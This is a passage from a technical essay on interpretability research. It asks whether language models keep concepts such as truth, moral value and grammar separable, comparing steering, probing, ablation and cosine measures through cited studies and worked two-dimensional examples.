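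With the original directions, the LLaMA model's openness grade differed by 3.1 points between the upward and downward pushes, and its neuroticism grade moved 3.5 points the other way. With perpendicular directions, these differences fell to 2.9 and 3.0. For agreeableness, the largest side effect grew from 2.8 to 3.1. Fluency also fell below the values in the team's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That study had found that strictly perpendicular directions made steering much weaker, and suggested that removing the shared components takes the directions outside the range of activations the model normally uses.

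Bhandari and colleagues made the writing directions perpendicular to each other, but the side effects remained, partly because the immediate effect on B's score depends on w_B · v_A. Later layers can add further effects. GPT-4o-mini may also have contributed if it tends to grade a calm character as more open and agreeable.

Overlapping directions can still have fairly separate effects. *PERSONA* (2026) steered along a direction for nervousness that had a correlation of 0.60 with the direction for carelessness, and nervousness changed much more than carelessness did. Overlap is still a disadvantage in theory. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analysed a simplified model and found in a small numerical example that interventions came closer to their intended results when the features were less aligned. Reducing overlap may help on average, but the cosine alone doesn't determine how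 steering along one direction in a given pair will affect the other concept.

### Four labelled concepts

In most experiments nobody knows every concept present in the text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by generating sentences from a grammar that labelled each one for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
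- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. The dataset had 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The concepts varied independently by default, but the team could make two concept values, such as science and positive sentiment, correlate by including more sentences that combined them.

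They ran the sentences through two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations. To see how cleanly the SAE features matched the concepts, they first used scores that need no intervention. One of these, *disentanglement*, starts from how important a feature is for predicting each concept. If pᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, then

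Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

with the logarithm scaled so that D runs from 0 to 1. A feature that predicts only one concept gets 1, and a feature that predicts them all equally gets 0. The SAEs scored high. Simple classifiers could also recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. The one low score was for *completeness*, because each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to do as well as it could.

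Mueller and colleagues therefore expected clean steering, and thought that if it failed, it would move the target concept too little rather than move other concepts. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used a probe at the final layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds.

Every SAE moved its targets in the right direction, but many features moved other concepts too. The team summarised each row of the effect matrix as

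selectivity = |effect on the target| / Σ |effects on values of the other concepts|

A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as much as all the off-target values together. These are the averages for SAEs trained on data where science and positive sentiment were only weakly correlated, at 0.1:

| SAE type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
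| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 |

(A top-K SAE keeps only the most active features for each input, and a sparse shift SAE learns from differences between pairs of sentences.)

The four concepts have eleven values in total, of which seven to nine belong to concepts other than the target. A selectivity of 0.29 therefore means a typical off-target value moved about 40% as far as the target, and 0.84 means about 15%. Some features were much more selective than the averages. Raising the correlation in the SAEs' training data to 0.9 gave broadly similar matrices, so correlated examples don't explain most of the side effects.

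Mueller and colleagues had chosen features for how well they detect a concept in the input. This may explain the result, because other researchers have found that the features controlling a model's output are mostly different ones. So the team repeated the experiment with the features that had the greatest estimated influence on the final probe. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly.

I would not apply these exact percentages to truth and moral value. Each concept was spread over about ten features, so pushing only one probably understates the intended effect and lowers selectivity. Five times the maximum activation is also a very strong push. But steering still moved unrelated concepts even though the experiment had perfect labels, crossed test sentences, and features that looked clean by every measure except completeness.

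### Features that don't interact may still not be selective

Mueller and colleagues also pushed two features at once. They call the features *disjoint* if the combined effect on a concept equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the first feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and the second raises them by 1 and 3. If pushing both features raises the log-odds of past tense by 3 and of positive sentiment by 4, the features are disjoint, but neither is selective because each one moves both concepts.

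The team found that at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's maximum, the summed effects predicted the combined effects with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. A researcher who showed only that two features don't interact would have missed the side effects.

This result was close to inevitable for the sparse shift SAEs. The team trained them on the final layer, where the probe also reads, and the effects of two vectors added at that layer always sum in a linear score. The ReLU and top-K SAEs are more informative because they come from a middle layer. Their results suggest that the layers between that one and the probe respond almost linearly to the added vectors.

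If effects add and also grow in proportion to strength, a researcher can combine features so that their side effects cancel. In the example above, adding three units of the first feature and subtracting one unit of the second would raise past tense by 5 and leave sentiment unchanged. The researcher has to measure the effect matrix first to find such a combination.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) looked for interactions differently. It applied two directions related to moral reasoning, one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapped them and measured how much the outcome changed. The order mattered less for the moral directions (0.719) than for the average of 100 random pairs (0.915). But about 8 of the random pairs depended on order just as little, so this is weak evidence of separate pathways. Like disjointness, this result can't rule out that each direction moves both concepts.

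### Representational independence

Adding a vector along a direction tests what effects that direction can have. To test whether the network ordinarily uses A's component when it computes B, the researcher removes that component instead.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) defines two directions as *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. It measures a direction's expression as the cosine similarity between the activation x and that direction.

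The requirement covers every layer because an effect that is absent where A is ablated can appear later, when a block reads A's component and writes something along v_B. Some pairs of orthogonal directions have failed this test because ablating one weakened the expression of the other in later layers.

Removing A's component shortens x, which raises its cosine with every direction perpendicular to v_A. If the component accounts for 10% of x's squared length, the cosine rises by about 5%. Reporting the dot product x · v_B as well would show whether B's component had changed.

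Passing the test is also not fully conclusive, because a network may keep several copies of the same information, in which case ablating one copy changes nothing. *Rule vs. Consequence* gave this explanation when ablating its two directions had almost no selective effect. The researcher has to confirm that the ablation damaged A before concluding anything from an unchanged B.

### Double dissociation

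If erasing A's directions destroys A and spares B, the two might be separate, but B might also be more robust, because the network stores more copies of it or its task is easier. Neuropsychologists face the same ambiguity with brain injuries, and their standard answer is to look for a *double dissociation*: one patient can no longer speak but still understands speech, while another speaks fluently but no longer understands it. Greater robustness can't explain both cases, because each ability survives damage that destroys the other.

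The robot study that edited wrist angles applied this idea to distance. MolmoBot needs a rough estimate of an object's distance while approaching it and a precise one to grasp it. The researchers trained one linear probe for near distances (under 15 cm) and another for far distances (15 to 70 cm). They then erased up to 32 far directions one at a time, retraining the far probe after each, as in INLP. The R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the R² for near distances stayed at 0.71. Erasing the near directions instead lowered the R² for near distances but not for far ones.

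The near and far probes had a cosine of 0.04. Two copies of the same probe, trained on different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.2, which set a low ceiling for the comparison. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling gives about 0.2, or an angle of nearly 80 degrees. The researchers also built artificial activations that stored distance along a single direction. The near and far probes trained on these were almost parallel, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.95, so splitting the distances into two ranges did not create the separation.

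These erasures tested what a probe can read, not what the robot does. A behavioural test would erase the near code and check whether the robot still approaches the object but fumbles the grasp, then erase the far code and check for the opposite. When the same team steered behaviour, the separation was less clean. A single direction could flip the gripper's open/close command, but it also disturbed the arm joints, and avoiding that took several more directions.

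*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) built directions from several sources, such as task instructions and the model's own earlier choices, and measured how much steering with each one changed the model's risk-taking. It then removed from each group of directions any component in the span of the other group. Both groups kept 92% of their effect on behaviour, so they mostly worked through different components.

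Directions that changed how the model described its own attitude to risk were less separate. Those built from risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed one other group at a time, but only 7% when they removed all the other groups together. Each single removal left enough of the shared component for the directions to keep working. If the developers removed only one overlapping concept from their truth direction, they could overestimate how much of its effect is independent of other concepts.

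### Objection: the push takes activations where they never go

A network's response to an activation it would never produce may reveal little about how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common interventions do leave the natural range, including ones that use a simple difference of means. They give a small network in which this matters. It has three units, each of which outputs zero when its total is negative:

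unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5  
unit 2: h₂ − 0.5  
unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network's answer is "A" if the outputs sum to more than zero. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 outputs zero for all four activations.

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 still output zero, but unit 3, which the network never uses on natural inputs, now outputs 0.5, and this changes the answer to A.

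Leaving the natural range can also be harmless, for instance when the unusual part lies along directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a penalty when training their interventions, but had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had relied on them. Distance from natural activations was poor at identifying these interventions. On a task about "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting reliance on a planted pathway, which means the interventions that relied on one tended to be closer to natural activations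 than the others.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later unit within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test detected reliance on the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units went outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

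They then checked unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task depended on this. But those interventions came from a training procedure that searched for effective directions after the team had barred it from using the main natural ones. A difference of means involves no search, so it is probably less likely to find an artificial route, though Grant and colleagues' example shows that it can.

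How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If the developers want to conclude that their model ordinarily mixes truth with value, a side effect through an unnatural pathway would mislead them. But if they plan to use this push as their edit, the side effect is real whichever pathway produces it. They could still apply the downstream test, because if the shift in moral value disappears when later units stay within their usual ranges, a gentler edit might avoid it.

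### Objection: the probe may be reading the wrong concept

Moving activations along the truth direction can raise a "moral value" score only because the value probe partly detects truth. The probe will do this if its training examples paired kindness with true statements.

The main remedy for confounded probes is to train them on crossed examples, in which the concepts vary independently. Mueller and colleagues trained their final-layer probes only on crossed examples of four concepts. Each probe had high accuracy on its own concept and chance accuracy on the other three, so confounded probes are unlikely to have produced the side effects.

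However, the check used natural sentences, and a push creates activations that those sentences don't produce. For example, the two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) from the discussion of transfer agreed almost perfectly on natural data because activations there hardly varied along the second axis. A push of one unit along that axis would raise one score by 5 and lower the other by 5, and no test on natural sentences could determine which was right. It therefore helps to read B with several probes, including a difference of means or one with a strong penalty on large weights, and to distrust an effect that appears in only one probe's scores.

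When another model grades the answers, the grader can be confounded in the same way, for example by giving longer answers higher marks on everything. Ong and colleagues checked for this and found that a second grader from a different model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), and that response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. The pattern that explained 64% of the variance under steering explained at most 10% in unsteered answers, so grader bias alone did not produce it. However, human raters reproduced the grader's ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours tested.

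## Why the measures disagree: one small example worked through

Sampling noise, badly fitted probes and unnatural pushes can all make measures of separability disagree. But the measures can disagree even when every measurement is exact, and a network whose activations have only two entries is enough to show why. Suppose each statement has a truth value t, which is 1 for true and −1 for false, and a moral value m, which is 1 for a report of a kind act and −1 for a cruel one. The activation is

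h = t a + m b

where a and b are fixed vectors. These are the writing directions by construction, since adding a to an activation raises t by one and leaves m alone. The exact reading directions, r_t and r_m, are the vectors that satisfy r_t · h = t and r_m · h = m for every statement.

### Case 1: the directions overlap, but the push has no side effect

Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and let all four kinds of statement be equally common. The activations are then

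| | Kind | Cruel |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| False | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1.6, −0.8) |

Both writing directions have length 1, so their cosine is a · b = 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The differences of means are 2a for truth and 2b for moral value, so their cosine is also 0.6.

To read truth without picking up moral value, r_t has to be perpendicular to b, which gives r_t = (1, −0.75). Similarly, r_m = (0, 1.25). The cosine between r_t and r_m is −0.6. A researcher who compared a and b would report that truth and moral value overlap, while one who compared r_t and r_m would report that they partly oppose each other. Both would probably expect side effects. Yet r_m · a = 0, so adding a does not change the moral score, and the truth probe does no better than guessing at moral value.

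*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) uses much the same two-dimensional picture and describes the overlap as a shear of the space. It also suggests how to find the reading and writing directions from pairs of statements that differ only in truth. In the worked example, the sum of a pair's activations is 2mb, which has no component along r_t, so the sums identify the reading direction. The difference is 2a or −2a, which identifies the writing direction.

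A researcher who confuses the two kinds of vector creates side effects. Adding r_t instead of a raises the truth score by 1.56 but lowers the moral score by 0.94. Reading moral value with b instead of r_m gives m + 0.6t, so adding a appears to raise moral value by 0.6 although m hasn't changed.

Real models show a similar gap between reading and writing. Sadeghi and Becker predicted how well each of their directions would steer by assuming that only the direction's component along the difference of means has an effect. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept. Directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. The researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions before reaching the limit on side effects, which wasn't enough to make up for the low cosine.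 The prediction was too low for Gemma, so the assumption is only roughly right.

Probes can sometimes make good steering directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B between conflicting instructions, such as JSON versus plain text. The direction that best separated the activations reached a compliance score of only 0.156, while the average of four logistic-regression probes reached 0.530.

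Ablation has the same problem. Suppose the developers try to remove moral value by ablating along the moral probe, r_m. This deletes the second entry of every activation and leaves (t + 0.6m, 0). The moral score is now zero, but the truth score has become t + 0.6m, so moral value now contaminates the truth readout. Ablating along b keeps the truth score at t, but the moral score becomes −0.6t instead of zero. The clean edit needs both vectors, one to measure and one to subtract:

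h → h − (r_m · h) b = t a

This is the edit that *LEACE* would make here. It is the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, whichever inner product measures the edit's size, so using it doesn't require deciding which angles are right.

### Case 2: the directions are perpendicular, but the examples are correlated

Now let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so that the model stores truth and moral value in separate entries. But suppose the researcher's true statements mostly report kind acts and the false ones mostly cruel acts, so that t and m agree in 75% of the examples and have a correlation of 0.5.

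Among the true statements m now averages 0.5, and among the false ones it averages −0.5. The difference of means for truth is therefore 2a + b = (2, 1), and the one for moral value is (1, 2). Their cosine is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

The exact probes are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a raw cosine of zero. Their covariance-weighted cosine is 0.5, the correlation between their scores on these examples. Although the truth probe responds only to truth, it classifies moral value with 75% accuracy.

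If the developers steer with the difference of means by adding a + 0.5b, they raise the truth score by 1 and, as a side effect, the moral score by 0.5. The network will process the altered moral component like any other, so the link between truth and value, which began as an accident of the examples, is now part of the edit. With crossed examples, the difference of means would be 2a, and steering with it would not change the moral score.

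An exact probe avoids this only because the example has no noise. If we add random noise with variance 0.75 to each entry of the activations, the formula for the best linear reader, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), gives a truth probe proportional to (1, 0.25). The probe gives moral value some weight because the noise makes the truth signal unreliable, and moral value is then a useful clue to truth.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the covariance-weighted cosine also tracks transfer for gender and general language tasks. Its R² was above 0.93 in every condition, while the raw cosine's fell as low as 0.06. But when they used a difference of means as the reference probe, the covariance-weighted cosine's R² dropped from 0.98 to 0.79. In Case 2, the difference of means for truth ranks a random kind example above a random cruel one 94%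 of the time, compared with 75% for the exact truth probe (counting ties as half), so the two vectors aren't interchangeable for measuring transfer.

### Case 3: the next layer combines the concepts

Keep the perpendicular directions from Case 2, but make the four kinds of statement equally common again. Every measure at this layer now gives zero or guessing, including the immediate effect of a push. Suppose, however, that the next layer adds

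max(0, t + m − 1)

along b. This term is 1 when a statement is both true and kind, and 0 otherwise. The moral score after the next layer is therefore 2 for true reports of kind acts, 1 for false ones, and −1 for reports of cruel acts.

If the developers ablate truth on a true report of a kind act, t becomes 0, the extra term disappears, and the moral score falls from 2 to 1. The ablation changes nothing on the other three kinds of statement. The moral score therefore falls by an average of 0.25 across all four, and a researcher who looked only at that average could dismiss an effect that halves the score on a quarter of the examples. In the reverse test, ablating moral value leaves truth unchanged at both layers.

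A strong push can also introduce the extra term where it would never occur naturally, as in Grant and colleagues' small network. Adding 3a to a true report of a cruel act raises t from 1 to 4, so the extra term becomes 2 and the moral score rises from −1 to 1.

### The three causes of disagreement

In the table below, the causal cosine is the cosine under the causal inner product, for an imaginary vocabulary in which truth and moral value are balanced. The last two rows give the effect of a push along the difference of means for truth, with the push scaled to raise the truth score by 1.

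| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, differences of means | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cosine, exact probes | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance-weighted cosine, exact probes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truth probe's accuracy on moral value | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Change in moral score, same layer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in moral score, next layer | not modelled | not modelled | 0 or 1 |

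The measures disagree in Case 1 because the side effect depends on how a reading direction aligns with a writing direction, and neither cosine measures that.

In Case 2, the model keeps truth and moral value apart, but the researcher's examples don't. Some of Sadeghi and Becker's results also depended on the texts they used. In their main experiment, a covariance-adjusted direction steered sentiment 76 to 100% as strongly as the difference of means did. But they had estimated the directions from longer reviews and then steered on short openings with a closing phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the range fell to 22 to 54%. Probing and steering still favoured different directions with the matched texts.

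In Case 3, measures of the first layer disagree with measures of the whole computation, because measuring the first layer's activations cannot show what the next layer will do with them.

### Why one method uses a covariance and the other an inverse covariance

The covariance-weighted cosine multiplies by Σ, the covariance of the activations, while the causal inner product multiplies by C⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. Word vectors act as reading directions, so the two matrices describe different things, and one measure can use a covariance and the other an inverse covariance without contradiction.

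Suppose we stretch one axis of the activations tenfold. To keep the same scores, every reading direction has to shrink tenfold along that axis. The variance of the activations along the axis rises by a factor of 100, while the variance of the reading directions falls by the same factor, so its inverse rises by a factor of 100. Σ and C⁻¹ therefore change together, and either one compensates for the smaller weights. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte give a similar reason for departing from the usual Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse covariance of the data because it compares data points rather than probe weights.

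In Case 1 the two matrices are identical. Let the imaginary vocabulary have four words, with the vectors r_t + r_m, r_t − r_m, −r_t + r_m and −r_t − r_m. (No real vocabulary has words that carry truth in this way, but the algebra still works.) Then C has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and

C⁻¹ = Σ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64)

Multiplying r_t by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which is a. Whitening with C also makes the two readers orthogonal, since r_mᵀ C⁻¹ r_t = r_m · a = 0.

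Σ and C⁻¹ give different directions when the examples are correlated. In Case 2, Σ r_t is (1, 0.5), the contaminated difference of means, while C⁻¹ r_t is still (1, 0). Park and colleagues avoided correlations in running text by drawing words evenly from the vocabulary, but an unbalanced vocabulary makes C⁻¹ vulnerable to the same problem.

Haufe and colleagues offer another way out. If the columns of W are readers for several concepts, and Σ_s is the covariance of their scores, the matching writing directions are the columns of

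Σ W Σ_s⁻¹

In Case 2, with probes for both truth and moral value, the last factor cancels the correlation and the formula returns exactly a and b. With a probe for truth alone, it returns a + 0.5b. The developers could therefore recover clean writing directions from correlated texts, as long as they had accurate probes for every concept that correlates with truth, which would be hard to achieve.

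Since C⁻¹ divides by variance, it should move a concept away from the axes along which the word vectors vary most. In Case 1, 80% of the squared length of r_t lies along the higher-variance axis of C, compared with 20% for a. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports a similar contrast in real models. Differences between word vectors lay mostly along high-variance axes in the four models where this was checked. Differences of mean activations leaned towards low-variance axes in all 17 models tested.

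The second pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions leaned the same way and the concepts leaned further than random directions in only 13 of the models. The same study counts against a strong reading of the causal inner product. The team used whitening to carry concepts from one language to another, then repeated the procedure with random axes in place of the covariance matrix's own. Whitening with the real axes beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with random axes beat it in 51.0%, so any benefit from whitening on that task didn't depend on the particular axes.

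The difference between reading and writing directions also matters when researchers transfer directions between models. A matrix that maps model A's activations to model B's also maps A's writing directions, but mapping A's reading directions requires the transpose of the map from B back to A. Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probes, while the transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The maps fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the maps.

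### Concepts that are active together

The three cases treat the angle between a and b as given. In practice, a network learns its directions from text, and correlations in that text can affect those directions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The autoencoder had far fewer dimensions than there were words, so the words' directions had to overlap, and one word's presence could affect the reconstruction of another. Researchers call this *interference* and have usually treated it as noise that a network should minimise. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when their directions overlap, each helps to reconstruct the other. The autoencoder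 clustered words by meaning when compression was tight or when training penalised large weights.

If language models do the same with truth and moral value, the overlap of 0.6 in Case 1 could itself come from training on text in which the two were correlated. Crossed examples would remove that correlation from the researcher's test, but not what the model had already learned. So the distinction between model and data applies only to the texts that a researcher chooses for the test.

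Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that an overlap matters only to the extent that the concepts are active together. For two features of a sparse autoencoder, they define

effective interference = overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude

The overlap is the dot product of the two unit-length writing directions. The frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and the magnitude is the average product of their activation strengths on those inputs. Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.6, are active together on 1% of inputs, and have an average product of 4. Their effective interference is 0.6 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.024. Two features with an overlap of 0.1 that are active together on half of inputs, with an average product of 1, have a higher effective interference of 0.05. If two features are never active together,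 their effective interference is zero whatever the angle between their directions. The two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction when the value is positive and partly cancel when it is negative.

In experiments on the small model Pythia-160M, the overlap between features rose as the autoencoders trained, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training had reduced overlap mainly where features were active together. When the autoencoders could learn separate reading and writing directions, features that were often and strongly active together tended to have overlapping writers, but the dot product of one feature's reader with the other's writer stayed close to zero. The autoencoders learned this arrangement, which is the same as in Case 1, without anyone designing it.

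Effective interference is an average, so it can hide large effects. In Case 1, the interaction between truth and moral value is 0.6 on half the statements and −0.6 on the other half, which averages to zero. With the Case 2 examples, the same directions would have an effective interference of 0.3. The Case 2 directions are perpendicular, so they have no overlap and their effective interference is zero, even though the truth probe predicts moral value with 75% accuracy. Costa and Tolooshams state that the measure implies nothing about downstream behaviour.

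Weighting overlap by its frequency on natural text can also mislead someone who wants to edit a model. Steering can activate a concept on inputs where it would normally be absent, so an overlap that almost never mattered on natural text can matter on every steered input.

### What each measure can and cannot establish

| Measure | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Whether two estimated vectors point in similar directions in one set of weights | Whether a push along one concept changes the other's score |
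| Causal inner product | Whether a push along C⁻¹w_A changes B's log-odds at the final layer | That the model treats the concepts as independent, or what happens in the middle layers |
| Probe transfer | Whether a given probe for A predicts B on a given set of examples | Whether the link is in the model or in the examples |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | How closely two probes' scores agree on a given set of examples | What either concept's writing direction would do |
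| Effective interference | How much two features' contributions reinforce or cancel each other on natural text | Any effect on later layers or on behaviour |
| Push A, read B at the same layer | The immediate side effect, w_B · v_A | What later layers do with the altered activation |
| Push A, read B later or in the answers | The side effect of that push, at that strength, on those texts | Whether the network normally uses A to compute B |
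| Ablate A, read B later or in the answers | Whether removing that component of A changes B on those texts | That B doesn't depend on A, if other copies of A remain |

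## What the tests have found for truth, sentiment and moral value

No published study seems to have applied all four tests of separability to truth and moral value, or to truth and sentiment. Researchers have run partial tests, mostly on related pairs such as moral value and grammar, moral approval and other kinds of approval, or agreement and pleasantness. The best-designed experiment doesn't involve truth, but its method would work for truth with little change.

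### Moral value against grammar and price

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value, all of which English speakers can describe as "good". The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. At the worst level, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". The resulting set of 68 sentences pairs each level of morality with each level of grammar. A second set of 68 keeps the grammar intact and adds a background object at one of four prices. For example, the kidney donor might notice a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist.

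People rated the first set of sentences from −10 to 10, with 41 raters per sentence on each scale. Their average moral and grammar ratings correlated at only 0.05, while the ratings from Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.46. The correlation was similar in two larger models (0.39 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B), and it was unrelated to model size across all the models tested.

The moral content of a sentence affected how Qwen2.5-7B rated its grammar, but grammar hardly affected the model's moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with human ones. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with human grammar ratings and at 0.45 with human moral ratings. It gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an equally flawless one about paying for clean water.

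Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the logarithm of the object's price (0.30). Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with retail prices instead of human ratings, which makes the result harder to interpret. People asked to rate the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donation and a watch might also give some weight to the kidney.

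A model could give low ratings to both immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences because both are rare in text. To test this, the team selected versions of the sentences that were equally probable under the model at every level of grammar. Moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40.

The large closed models in the comparison did not confuse different kinds of value in their ratings. Some smaller closed models confused economic value with moral value, and in GPT-5.4 nano the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46. OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, also mixed the kinds of value. A large model that answers correctly might therefore still have overlapping representations, but outsiders can't inspect its activations to check.

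### The same pairs inside the models

For the open models, Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value from separate examples, such as 48 very good and 48 very bad actions. They scored the 68 sentences along each direction and correlated the scores. This correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine of the two directions. Morality and grammar vary independently in the test sentences, so the choice of sentences can't explain a high correlation.

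The correlation for morality and grammar in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. The influence was again one-sided, since morality scores depended only on morality, while grammar scores depended on both grammar and morality.

A model could produce this one-sided pattern even if it stored the two values in a way that a better probe could separate. Take the overlapping directions a and b from Case 1, with a cosine of 0.6, and suppose that moral content moves activations five times as far as grammar does:

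h = g a + 5m b

Here g is 1 for good grammar and −1 for bad, and m is 1 for good morals and −1 for bad. Scoring grammar along a gives g + 3m, which mostly tracks morality. Scoring morality along b gives 5m + 0.6g, which hardly depends on grammar. An exact probe for grammar would still recover g, so the correlation of 0.75 doesn't show that grammar is inseparable from morality at that layer. The grammar ratings are better evidence of a real confusion between the two, because they are the model's own answers and no researcher chose how to read them.

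For morality and price, the sign of the correlation depended on the layer:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.33 | −0.56 |

In the Qwen model, sentences about good deeds scored as more valuable at layer 9 but less valuable at layer 17. The relation was strongly positive in the model's answers, so the correlation at layer 17, the larger of the two, had the wrong sign for predicting behaviour.

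### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues next tested whether the moral direction affects the other ratings. Ordinary ablation did not reliably disturb even the moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

h → h − 2(h · v)v

They call this "double ablation", but it reverses the moral component instead of removing it, so an activation that scored 3 along the moral direction now scores −3.

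Reversing the direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, one layer at a time, lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation should have become negative if the direction had carried all the moral information, so a large part of that information must have remained elsewhere. The correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also improved at some middle layers, and ratings of animal size, a control task, did not change.

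The team concludes that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements. That is probably right, but the experiment doesn't show that deleting the moral direction would fix them. Suppose the economic rating is p + cm, where p depends on price and m on morality. If all the moral influence passed through the reversed direction, the new rating would be p − cm, which correlates with price exactly as well as before on crossed sentences. In this simple linear picture, the correlation can rise only if some moral influence reaches the rating by another route, so that the reversed part cancels it. The cancellation would be complete if each route carried half the influence.

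The reverse test for price is uninformative. Reversing the economic direction had no consistent effect even on the economic ratings, possibly because they were already so inaccurate.

The overlap also appeared in versions of the models that had no instruction training. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary text, where the same words, especially "good", express many kinds of value.

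### Moral approval and other approval

Prudence and good manners are closer to morality than grammar and price are. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared them with morality in 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", and a pair about prudence contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting to inspect it. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated from 0 to 3 how much each difference was a moral one. The 80 moral pairs that the team kept averaged 2.8, and the 107 pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence averaged 0.2.

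The models completed each phrase followed by "is" or "is morally". The approval score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones.

The *approval direction* is the average difference between the better and worse versions in each pair. The *category direction* is the average difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms, whether good or bad.

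The approval direction from moral pairs had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with the approval directions from the other norms. In all 14 models, adding the non-moral approval direction at three quarters of the model's depth raised its approval of everything tested, including moral phrases and descriptions of things such as harvests. The rise was 40 to 240% of the usual gap between the better and worse versions of a pair.

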